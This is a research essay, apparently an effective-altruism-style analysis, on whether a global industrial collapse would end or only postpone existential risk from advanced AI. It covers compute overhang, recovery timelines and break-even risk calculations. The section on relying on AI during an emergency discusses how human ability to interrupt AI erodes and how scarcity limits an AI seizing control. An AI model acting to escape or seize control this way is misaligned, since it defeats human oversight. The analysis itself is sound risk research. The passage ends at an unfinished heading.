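According to the compute overhang argument, an interruption could make the eventual arrival of advanced AI more sudden. While hardware is scarce, researchers keep finding better methods. When hardware is available again, they apply several years of improvements all at once, and AI abilities jump faster than safety work can keep up.

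How big the jump would be depends on how much researchers could discover with little compute. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the factor by which better methods multiply the value of compute, and E is the compute available for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how strongly progress depends on experiments. The paper estimates that A has been growing about 3.5-fold a year.

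Suppose a collapse cut experimental compute to a tenth of its previous level for five years. If methods kept improving at the old rate, A would rise more than 500-fold, creating an enormous overhang. If progress were proportional to experimental compute (λ = 1), A would not even double. With λ = 0.5, it would rise about sevenfold, which is less than the usual gain from methods and hardware together in one year. These last two figures would be lower if new ideas got harder to find.

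The evidence on λ is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past algorithmic improvements developers could have found with limited compute. It concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, which supports the overhang argument. But a collapse would also kill researchers, cut off communications and leave most of the survivors looking for food.

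The usual reply to the overhang argument is that hardware would return slowly, since new chip factories take years to build even in a healthy economy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that general abilities tend to improve smoothly with compute, and that the dramatic gains it examines came with roughly tenfold increases in training compute. If chip production returned one factory at a time, AI abilities would probably rise in steps that people could anticipate.

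This reply is weaker if the chips survive and only the power fails, because repairing the grid could bring millions of them back into use within months. But if the repair took only a year or two, researchers would have little time to improve their methods. The dangerous case is an uneven collapse in which researchers in a spared region work for years with little compute and then gain access to a large stock of intact chips elsewhere.

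A sudden jump might not be worse than gradual progress. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels of ability. This result assumes an advance is equally risky whether it comes quickly or slowly. If rapid advances are riskier, as people who worry about overhang believe, the pause could do harm. In a collapse, compute would not grow during the interruption, so the benefit would disappear. If nobody learned anything about safety in that time, the interruption would only prolong people's exposure to whatever AI was still running.

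### Would anyone still be building AI?

A collapse might instead lead people to abandon AI. A Taiwan war alone would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, according to an estimate quoted in *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026). Private companies pay for most AI development and expect to recover the money from customers. In a far larger disaster, those customers would be gone, and voters would want electricity for water pumps and fertilizer. The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) observes that companies can postpone training new models while they keep selling existing ones, so companies short of energy would readily cut training.

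Smaller shocks have not had this effect. After the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged that even a long crisis probably would not derail the growth of AI compute, though it could slow data center construction and investment from the Gulf. Governments at war have also paid for expensive technology that they hoped would bring victory. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but its factories were never bombed. Germany kept making V-2 rockets under heavy bombing, which suggests that damage alone does not make a government give up such projects.

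The argument that a collapse would cause a general retreat from AI is convincing for places where people are starving and the state has broken down, but much weaker for a government that can still feed its people and has an enemy. Such a government might drop chatbots and commercial products but keep developing military AI, with less public scrutiny.

### Relying on AI to run the emergency

A damaged government might need AI for more than weapons. If many of its officials and engineers were dead or cut off, it could use AI systems to ration food, schedule electricity, route trucks and decide which transformers to repair first. The systems might do this well, and many people could die if the government refused to use them.

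Human control could weaken gradually. An official who has to approve thousands of decisions a day cannot check them properly, and after some months of good results will probably stop trying. TheWhiteBox, a technology newsletter, describes a similar tradeoff in the Iran war, where AI brought faster decisions on a larger scale, but with less transparency and more risk of error. People would also lose the skill to do the work by hand, or never learn it. Eventually, switching the systems off might stop food deliveries, so nobody would dare to do it even if the systems behaved strangely. Sienicki and Sienicki count the ability to interrupt AI as part of human control, and people would no longer have that ability in practice.

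It would also be harder to argue for caution. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that people in a poorer and more desperate world may be willing to try anything that could solve their problems. Software adopted in an emergency could then stay in use after the emergency ends, as emergency powers often do.

Scarcity would give people some protection against an AI system seizing control. In a ruined economy, AI systems would depend on human crews to repair pumps, replace failed chips and guard the power supply, so a system that seized control would soon need the cooperation of the people it had taken it from. This protection would weaken as the economy recovered, especially if robots took over the repairs. A government could keep more control by running several separate systems, having people practise the systems' work without them, and setting an expiry date for the systems'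 authority.

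## How long would it take to rebuild advanced AI?

Rebuilding the ability to make advanced AI would probably take one to three decades if engineers and institutions survived the collapse, and around one or two centuries if the people who remembered how industry worked died before it was restored. If humanity fell back to subsistence farming or further, rebuilding could take anywhere from a few centuries to several thousand years, and it might never happen.

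These figures are uncertain, partly because most research on recovery considers only how industry in general would be rebuilt, and an industrial society can still be a long way from advanced AI. The first time, 140 years passed between the opening of the first public power stations in 1882 and Nvidia's release of the H100 AI chip in 2022.

### The order of rebuilding

Rebuilding would have to start with food, because people who spend all day feeding themselves can't run a power station. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched civilizational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, describes the early steps in an unfinished draft that relies on *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about restarting civilization. She estimates that with good seed, manure, crop rotation and simple tools, one farm worker could support five other people, some of whom could start making things.

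Survivors would need a lot of heat to make most of what they wanted. They could fire bricks over wood, build a crude kiln from them, and then use that kiln to make bricks for a better one. In a good kiln, they could make glass, pottery, and quicklime for mortar and concrete. Metalworking would be easier than it was for their ancestors, because they could melt down scrap long before they had to smelt ore.

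Small amounts of electricity are easier to produce than most people assume. Rodriguez mentions civilians in the Bosnian War who built floating generators from car alternators, and researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That averages 5.7 kilowatts, enough to run and cool about four H100s. A 100-megawatt data center needs more than 17,000 times as much, which requires large power stations, transformers, long transmission lines and people who can balance supply and demand.

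Making bulk chemicals requires mines and transport as well as power. Sulfuric acid is used in fertilizer, batteries, explosives and detergents, and chip factories use a far purer form of it. Miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulfur, so survivors would have to extract sulfur from pyrite, which is a harder chemical process.

Precision machinery comes next, and salvage would make it much easier to rebuild. Early toolmakers needed 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screw thread, according to Rodriguez, but anyone who finds a good lead screw in a ruined workshop can use it to cut more. In the 1980s, one machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

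People could make simple chips again once they had good machine tools, pure chemicals and reliable power. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage, though with wafers and chemicals he could buy. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. Advanced chips would therefore be a separate and much later step, and large data centers would come after them because they need the chips in bulk.

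Survivors wouldn't have to follow this order strictly. They could use old computers for decades before they could make new ones, and an intact dam could give a town power before it had a decent steelworks.

### Why chips would lag behind everything else

The early steps of rebuilding can happen in one region with a modest population. But even making tires requires long-distance trade, because rubber trees grow only in the tropics, and making advanced chips requires something close to a world economy.

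The economist Robin Hanson (2007) explains in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that people in a larger society can specialize more narrowly and get better at their work, so the society can make some products that a small one could not make at all. The value of a specialist's skills also depends on the surrounding economy. Hanson's example is a nuclear engineer, whose skills may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. The skills of an expert in extreme ultraviolet mirrors would similarly lose their value after a collapse.

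A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, and its owner can pay for it only because the phone makers and AI companies that buy its chips sell to customers worldwide. A country of ten million survivors might have every necessary expert and still lack the money to build the factory, or enough use for its chips.

Rebuilding chip production would take practical experience as well as scientific knowledge. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 steps and a failure at any step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, 37% of the chips work, but at 99%, only about one in 23,000 does. A textbook may get a competent team to 99%, but further improvement comes from years of running the machines, measuring what went wrong and making small corrections, and very little of what people learn this way is in print.

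In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez says that the more useful knowledge is to survivors, the more people tend to have it. General practitioners, for example, are more common than brain surgeons and would matter more. She roughly estimates that plenty of chemists with doctorates would remain even if 99% of people died. This pattern is a good reason to expect medicine and farming to survive. Chipmaking is close to the worst case because each step depends on a small group of people whose specialist skills would be of little use in a famine.

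China's experience shows how hard advanced chips are to make even without a disaster. It has 1.4 billion people, a huge industrial base and access to the published science, yet export controls have cut it off from some of the specialist suppliers, and its output of AI chips is still far behind Nvidia's. South Korea was a war-ruined farming country in 1953, and by the mid-1980s Samsung was making advanced memory chips there. But Samsung bought designs and equipment from the United States and Japan, which would not be possible after a global collapse.

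Population could recover fairly fast. Rodriguez points out that at 2.2% a year, the highest growth rate the world has ever reached, a population grows roughly tenfold in a century. The world had about three billion people when engineers invented the integrated circuit. If a collapse killed 90% of humanity, the 800 million survivors could reach three billion again in about 60 years at that rate. It would probably take longer, because growing that fast requires enough food and medicine to keep most children alive.

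### Estimates that start from hunting and gathering

Rodriguez's draft contains the most detailed published attempt to quantify recovery. She deliberately starts from a pessimistic scenario in which survivors lose both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects them to return to farming within years if the climate is suitable, because farming arose independently in several parts of the world soon after the last ice age. Getting from farming to industry would be harder.

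The industrial revolution has happened only once, so she treats it as a matter of chance and estimates the average wait for one if history were rerun many times. If ours happened about when we should have expected, the average wait is about 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. If ours came unusually early, so that only one rerun in ten would have had one by now, the average is about 90,000 years.

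She then adjusts for everything that survivors would have and the first farmers lacked:

| Effect on the speed of recovery | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover materials, less the resources already used up | 0.5× | 1.5× |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1× | 2× |
| Population growth | 1.1× | 3× |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5× | 10× |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9× | 1× |
| All of them multiplied together | 2.7× | 90× |

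This is the source of her claim that recovery would be about 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. She writes that she added the multipliers, but only multiplying them gives her figures. Her best case is 100 to 3,700 years, which is 10,000 years divided by 90 for the low end and by 2.7 for the high end. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives her pessimistic case of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

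The largest multiplier, for institutions and values, is also the one she trusts least. She calls her view of them very speculative, and without this multiplier the best case would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The ranges are also too narrow, because they start from the average wait and ignore the spread around it. Including that spread would widen the best case to between about six and 11,000 years. A society could not go from hunting and gathering to modern industry in six years, so the method can't be right at the fast end.

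Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020. When she posted it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong and that it didn't reflect later changes in her views. She had become more worried about permanent stagnation. But in the 2021 interview, her best guess was still that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most.

Hanson's estimate is much longer. He imagines about 100 survivors living close together as hunter-gatherers, and expects their descendants to regain modern levels of population and productivity within 20,000 years. He assumes they would grow at the pace of early farmers, whose numbers doubled about every thousand years. Twenty doublings turn 100 people into roughly 100 million, so the estimate is long mostly because that rate is slow. Rodriguez thinks a farming population could recover from a 90% loss in about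 240 years, which would take 3,300 years at Hanson's rate. Her rate seems more realistic while good land is empty and people understand hygiene, and using it would greatly shorten his estimate.

In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to an industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 to industrialize. The 2,500-year figure has the best evidence, since it draws on a study of 23 historical series of growing social complexity. But the people in those series had no written records of later stages to learn from, so survivors with libraries might recover faster.

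A commenter on Rodriguez's draft argues that rebuilding industry would take only about 200 years, with one century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to industrialize with the help of old machines and diagrams. The commenter says progress was slow in the past because people had to invent each thing and rulers preferred monuments to research, but a ruler who knew that cannons and aircraft were possible would fund their development.

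All of these estimates are vague about what level of technology counts as recovery. Another commenter takes Rodriguez's endpoint to be roughly the technology of 1945, 77 years before the H100. Adding those 77 years would hardly change an estimate of 3,700 years, but it would nearly double her lowest figure.

Most people who have studied whether civilization would recover at all are optimistic. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at "well over 95%" even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left eight million alive. In her draft, Rodriguez estimates 97% to 99.99% by comparing her recovery times with the yearly chance of a natural extinction. Her estimate is overconfident because it leaves out the possibility that people survive for a very long time without ever industrializing.

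### Used-up resources and a warmer climate

Survivors would have to rebuild after the most accessible coal, oil and ores had already been used. People usually worry about coal, because Britain industrialized on it. Rodriguez argues that some accessible coal remains, citing the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's entire output in 1850. Because it is a surface mine, people could dig there without very advanced equipment. They would still have to live nearby or have railways to carry the coal, and the area might be a poor place to grow food.

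Charcoal burns hotter and cleaner than coal, and forests grow back, but making it takes a lot of land and labor. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports Dartnell's answer to whether people could build an industrial civilization without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He thinks the best route might combine wood for heat with renewable electricity. Early industry would struggle more to get enough heat than enough electricity, because making metal, glass, concrete and fertilizer takes a lot of heat.

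Oil would be harder to replace, since much of the remaining oil lies under deep water or in rock that drillers have to fracture. Cars can run on wood gas or alcohol, as many did in Europe during the world wars, but these fuels couldn't power nearly as many cars as are on the road today.

Metals would be easier to obtain, at least for a while. Cities and landfills contain vast amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminum, often in higher concentrations than any ore. But iron rusts, and every round of recycling loses some material. People rebuilding after fifty years would have plenty of metal to salvage, but after a thousand years most of it might have corroded into the soil.

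Hanson doubts that depletion would matter much, because growth rates do not seem to depend heavily on natural resources. That may be true of modern economies that can trade for what they lack, but it is less reassuring for a poor society that has to find its own fuel. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft warns that depletion could prevent reindustrialization, not just delay it. If energy and minerals cost too much, the economy might never grow faster than the population, and people would stay too poor to industrialize. MacAskill has written that his confidence in recovery would drop below 90% if the easily accessible fossil fuels were gone.

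A warmer climate could do more lasting harm. Rodriguez became more pessimistic after she wrote the draft, mainly for this reason. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. Rich countries can cope with a lot of heat with irrigation, new crop varieties and imports, but survivors would have few of those.

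### Books, ruins and knowing that it can be done

The world has about 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. Books in dry places can last for centuries. Only an extraordinary disaster could destroy every copy of a standard chemistry textbook, and Rodriguez thinks people could learn most of what they need for survival from print.

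Survivors would have to keep reading and practicing to retain their technical skills. People in Vanuatu's Torres Islands lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans mostly stopped making concrete buildings for many centuries, even though Roman ones were still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills. Most pupils turn out worse than their teacher, so a skill declines unless enough people learn it for a few to surpass the teacher. Books slow this decline but do not stop it, because skills such as welding are hard to learn from a manual.

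Knowing that a technology is possible might save even more time. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses the philosopher Karim Jebari's argument that people might not industrialize a second time. Farming began in many places but industry in only one, even though China and Bengal seemed to have most of the ingredients. MichaelA suggests that British industry may have spread too quickly for anyone else to industrialize independently. David Manheim's answer, in a comment, seems better. He says earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible, and survivors would have that awareness unless almost all knowledge disappeared.

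History offers some support for the idea that rebuilding would be faster than industrializing the first time. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, while a similar change took the first industrial countries centuries. He does not expect survivors to move as fast as China, which could learn from countries that already had industry. Survivors would have more help than the first industrial countries but less than China, because they would have books and wrecked machines but no foreign engineers, suppliers or loans.

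Recovering from a collapse that spares libraries and engineers should therefore take far less time than any of the estimates above. Most of the time in those estimates is for inventing cities, science and industry, which the survivors would not have to do again. Some survivors would have run power stations and chip factories, and their problems would be food, order, spare parts and trade. The advantage of having their experience would fade as these workers aged, especially if they had no working machines on which to train successors.

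### How saved methods would shorten the last stretch

Survivors would also have a head start in AI itself if they still had the methods of the 2020s. They could match the abilities of pre-collapse AI with much less compute than its developers used, and so with older kinds of chips.

How much less compute would be needed depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, and estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, or falls 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds several-fold yearly rates in the literature, but its author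 doesn't trust the exact numbers.

The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. It tracks how quickly later models match an earlier model's score with less training compute. A critic of the LessWrong version objects that a few models drive the result, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their makers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any other model looks efficient by comparison.

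A rate of 3-fold a year is a reasonable middle figure. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by published estimates. Suppose that industry collapsed at the end of 2026 and that the methods known by then survived. That gives at least four years of improvements, so matching GPT-4 would take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴ = 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 81 ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

The next table converts this into chips of different generations, each running for a year at 40% of its top speed.

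| Nvidia chip | Released | Manufacturing generation | Chips needed with 2022 methods | Chips needed with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 1,600 | 20 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 5,100 | 63 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 12,700 | 160 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 76,000 | 930 |
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 400,000 | 5,000 |

Chips from 2012 would be enough for the training. Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee switched on that year, had 18,688 K20X chips. These chips have little memory and slow connections, so running them at 10% of their top speed is more realistic than 40%. At that speed, Titan could have done the training in about a year with 2026 methods, or 86 years with 2022 methods.

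TSMC made the A100 and all the older chips in the table without extreme ultraviolet lithography, so a recovering world could match GPT-4 without rebuilding the most difficult machine in the industry. It would also skip about ten years of chip development at the original pace, which is a large saving after a collapse of a few decades but negligible after one of a thousand years. Engineers would still have to get from the first transistor to the chips of 2012, which took 65 years the first time.

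The result depends heavily on the yearly rate of progress. Training a match for GPT-4 would take 25,000 K20X chips if progress were 2-fold a year, but only about 300 if it were 6-fold. At 60-fold, a single H100 could do it in about an hour. That isn't believable, so a 60-fold rate can't have held for this ability over four years.

The saving might also be smaller for survivors with little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. A run of 2.5 × 10²³ operations is about the size of GPT-3's, so a survivor with thousands of chips would still benefit, but one with a dozen might gain much less. Both would also need the training data and unpublished practical know-how.

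Saved methods would make it easier to reproduce only the abilities that AI had before the collapse. If the collapse came before anyone had built advanced AI, survivors would have to find the remaining methods themselves, and might need much better chips than those of 2012 to do it.

### Plausible ranges

The ranges below are judgments informed by the estimates above, not calculated from a model. They measure the time from the collapse until people can again build advanced AI. In the first case, the low end assumes that most existing chips survive and the grid comes back quickly, and the high end assumes that engineers have to rebuild chip factories and their suppliers. The second case assumes that large-scale industry takes 25 to 90 years to return. Going from there to advanced chips took 140 years the first time, and the range assumes it would take between a quarter of that and slightly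 more than all of it. The third case has the least evidence. A society that still had farming, towns and books would probably be near the low end, and one that fell back to hunting and gathering would probably be near the high end or beyond it.

| Case | What people start with | What would probably hold them up longest | Plausible time to recovery (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short interruption | Engineers, institutions, many working machines | Chip factories and their suppliers | 5 to 30 years |
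| Decades-long loss | Books, scrap, a few elderly experts | Lost practical skill, a smaller population, weak world trade | 60 to 250 years |
| Centuries-long loss | Some books, ruins, the knowledge that it was once possible | Cheap energy, stable states, industry itself | 250 to 5,000 years, possibly much longer or never |

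## Would the danger end, or only be postponed?

A global industrial collapse would probably only postpone the danger from advanced AI. It could end the danger if humanity never recovered, but most people who study the long-term future would call that an existential catastrophe too. If humanity did recover, the total risk would fall only if the second attempt at AI were safer than the first. On one plausible set of numbers, the second attempt would have to be about half as dangerous.

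### Why waiting does not shrink a transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted "state risks" with "step risks" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Toby Ord calls a step risk a "transition risk".

A state risk grows with time, but a transition risk does not. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war, a state risk, were 0.1%, the total chance would be about 1% over ten years and nearly 10% over a century. Building advanced AI is a transition risk. If it carries a 10% risk, moving the date from 2030 to 2230 leaves the risk at 10% unless the people who build it in 2230 do something differently. People therefore have a reason to leave a state risk as soon as they can, but a transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay, according to the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*.

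Two economists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cover both kinds of risk with one formula. In a simplified version, the yearly danger is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of technological progress and ζ measures how much speed matters. Crossing a given stretch of progress takes a time proportional to 1/v, so the total danger over that stretch is proportional to

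v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 0, the danger is a pure state risk, which depends on time spent exposed, so crossing the dangerous stretch at half the speed doubles it. If ζ is 1, each advance carries a set risk however quickly it is made, so speed makes no difference. If ζ is greater than 1, a slower crossing is safer. The formula does not include the starting date. A collapse would certainly change that date, but it would change the danger only if the recovered world crossed the stretch at a different speed or in better or worse conditions.

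A collapse would also make humanity repeat dangerous periods it has already survived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialization and hazards of biotechnology again. In a worked example of a state risk, they find that jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. Falling back ten years would lower the chance by roughly the same amount. They conclude that broad technological progress tends to make humanity safer in the long run if governments respond sensibly to the risks, though they call its effect on transition risks ambiguous.

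AI may not be a pure transition risk. Gan divides its danger into a step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger model, and a state hazard, which comes from having a model in use and grows every month. If AI does its damage gradually, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* suggests it might, the state hazard could be the larger part. A pause in which companies kept selling their existing models would stop only the step hazard. A collapse that shut down nearly every model would stop both, but only until people rebuilt AI.

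### The only permanent end

In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that industry can develop only once on any planet, because the first industrial species uses up the coal, oil and high-grade ores that any successor would need. He therefore rejected the common idea that another intelligent species would take over if humanity failed, and called industrial development "a one-shot affair" (quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*). If he was right, a deep enough collapse would permanently end the danger from AI on Earth.

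Hoyle's argument is much stronger for a species that evolved long after us than for human survivors, who would still have some coal, plenty of scrap metal and libraries. After several million years, the metal and the books would be gone. Even then, Brian Tomasik is less certain than Hoyle. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he guesses about a 10% chance that another species would colonize space if humans died out. A species capable of that could probably also build AI.

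Recovery could also stop partway. People might regain farming, towns, railways and electric light, but never rebuild the world economy that chip factories depend on. They would be safe from advanced AI, and many of them might live well, so this outcome might not count as an existential catastrophe.

A permanent industrial collapse would probably count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, which covers lost potential as well as extinction. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers forever. He counts this alongside extinction because it would prevent nearly everything that thousands of later generations could have achieved.

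If humanity never recovered, it would also die out eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. At that rate, humanity would last at least 870,000 years on average.

Whether 870,000 years is a tragedy depends on what it is compared with. If 100 million people were alive at any time and each lived for 40 years, more than two trillion people would be born in that time, almost twenty times as many as have ever lived. But a technological civilization might last for hundreds of millions of years and settle other planets, so anyone who values the number of good lives would still see an enormous loss, while someone who thinks two trillion decent lives are plenty might not.

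Some pure negative utilitarians would disagree for a different reason. They hold that only reducing suffering matters, and they fear that a civilization that spread through space would spread suffering with it. They might not see it as a loss if humanity stayed on Earth with simple tools. Tomasik added a note in 2015 saying that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI. He still supported reducing AI risk because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably colonize space itself. He does not endorse disaster shelters and similar recovery measures, except perhaps where they also keep society stable.

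People who care only about those alive today have little stake in whether industry returns in three hundred years. But they have a strong reason to prevent the collapse, since they or their families could die in it.

### How much safer the second attempt would have to be

Suppose that without a collapse, the development of advanced AI has a probability p of ending in existential catastrophe. After a collapse, humanity keeps its long-term prospects only if it recovers, avoids every other existential catastrophe along the way, and then survives the second attempt. Let r be the chance of recovery, h the yearly risk from causes other than AI, T the delay in years, and p₂ the AI risk of the second attempt. The chance of loss after a collapse is then

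L = 1 − r(1 − h)^T(1 − p₂).

Take p = 10%, which is Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI this century, and r = 97%, the low end of Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of the chance of recovery. Let the delay be 200 years and the yearly background risk 0.01%. If the second attempt is exactly as dangerous as the first, so that p₂ is also 10%, then

L = 1 − 0.97 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 14.4%.

The collapse has raised the total risk from 10% to 14.4%, because AI is as dangerous as before and humanity has also risked never recovering or suffering another disaster during the delay.

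For the collapse to break even, the second attempt has to be safer by enough to cover those added risks. Setting L equal to p and solving for p₂ gives the highest AI risk that the second attempt could carry:

p₂ = 1 − (1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − h)^T].

With these numbers, the limit is 1 − 0.90 ÷ 0.9508, or about 5.3%. The second attempt would have to be roughly half as dangerous as the first. If p is 50%, the limit is about 47%, so a small improvement would be enough.

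The table shows how the results change with other assumptions about recovery. The yearly background risk is 0.01% throughout.

| Chance of recovery and delay | Total loss if p₂ is 10% | Break-even p₂ if p is 10% | Break-even p₂ if p is 50% | Break-even p₂ if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 20 years | 11.1% | 8.9% | 49.4% | 89.9% |
| 97%, 200 years | 14.4% | 5.3% | 47.4% | 89.5% |
| 90%, 200 years | 20.6% | Impossible | 43.3% | 88.7% |
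| 90%, 2,000 years | 33.7% | Impossible | 32.1% | 86.4% |

"Impossible" means that even a perfectly safe second attempt would leave humanity worse off. If p is 10%, this happens once the chance of recovery falls to about 90%. Without easily accessible fossil fuels, MacAskill would put the chance of recovery below that.

The results depend less on h. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports Ord's figures as 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These add up to about 0.2% per century, compared with the 1% used for h in the calculation above. Using Ord's total would raise the break-even limit only from 5.3% to 6.8%, but h matters much more over thousands of years.

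The worse someone expects the first attempt to go, the less the second has to improve on it for the collapse to break even. At p = 90%, half a percentage point is enough, because the collapse puts at risk a future that humanity had only a 10% chance of reaching anyway. But an improvement that small would only offset the risk from the collapse itself. If alignment is so hard that the first attempt would almost certainly fail, the second could easily fail for the same reason, and then the collapse would have achieved nothing.

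### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the people the collapse would kill. It measures only whether humanity keeps its long-term prospects, so if recovery were equally likely, a collapse that killed five billion people would score the same as one that killed nobody. On almost any ordinary view of ethics, those deaths would be the most important fact about a collapse.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, about 8.3 billion people, and a collapse would kill 3 billion. If the probability p of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the expected number of deaths from AI is 830 million, far fewer than 3 billion. It exceeds 3 billion only if p is above about 36%. But the AI figure depends on a guess about p, whereas the 3 billion deaths would be certain once a collapse happened.

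The formula also treats every future that avoids catastrophe as equally good. A recovered world might build AI safely and then use it to entrench a cruel government, or it might turn out kinder than ours.

The calculation also has no separate term for dangerous technologies other than AI, such as engineered diseases, which the recovering world would have to develop or avoid again. If repeating the industrial and nuclear ages added a one-time risk of 2%, the break-even limit at p = 10% would fall from 5.3% to 3.4%.

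Finally, r and T are not independent. A longer delay usually means a deeper collapse, with more knowledge lost and a lower chance of recovering at all. The table changes one while keeping the other fixed, which makes long delays look better than they would be.

### What a delay is worth

For someone who cares equally about all future generations, a delay of two hundred years hardly matters in itself when the future spans millions of years. In a survey of earlier models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that even very long delays can in theory be best from this point of view if they lower existential risk.

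The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until advanced AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that the AI goes well. Delaying AI by another year reduces the chance of surviving by a fraction h, so it improves the chance of a good outcome only if the chance of AI going well rises by a larger fraction over the same year.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* roughly estimated in 2022 that AI would have about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone built superintelligence immediately, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% is a relative gain of 2%, which is 200 times the yearly background risk of 0.01%. If those guesses are anywhere near right, waiting a year would reduce the overall risk substantially if alignment research continued, but would increase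 it slightly if there were no research.

Most of the delay caused by a collapse would pass without alignment research. In the 97% and 200-year case, if p is 50%, the second attempt has to be 2.6 percentage points safer for the collapse to break even. If alignment research improves safety by one percentage point a year, researchers would achieve that in less than three years of ordinary work. Two centuries of delay would not make the second attempt safer unless the survivors restarted the research or changed in some other way that made them safer builders of AI.

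Gan's model, which relies on forecasters' judgments, leads to a similar conclusion. If a company devotes all its compute to safety research, the hazard from its later AI models halves about every 2.9 months, so a year of this would cut the hazard by a factor of more than 16. But safety research in Gan's model requires compute, and very little would be available after a collapse.

People alive today have more to lose from a delay. In his paper, Bostrom mainly takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, in which only the interests of people who already exist count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. On those numbers, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the risk of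 killing everyone is below 97%. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic worries that people will quote the paper as if it supported acceleration in general. A reply there describes the person-affecting perspective as one possible part of a more plausible view, not the whole truth.

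A collapse looks terrible from the person-affecting perspective, even to someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. Many existing people would die early, the survivors would probably live shorter and harder lives, and nobody alive today would benefit from a safer second attempt two hundred years later.

### How a deliberate pause compares

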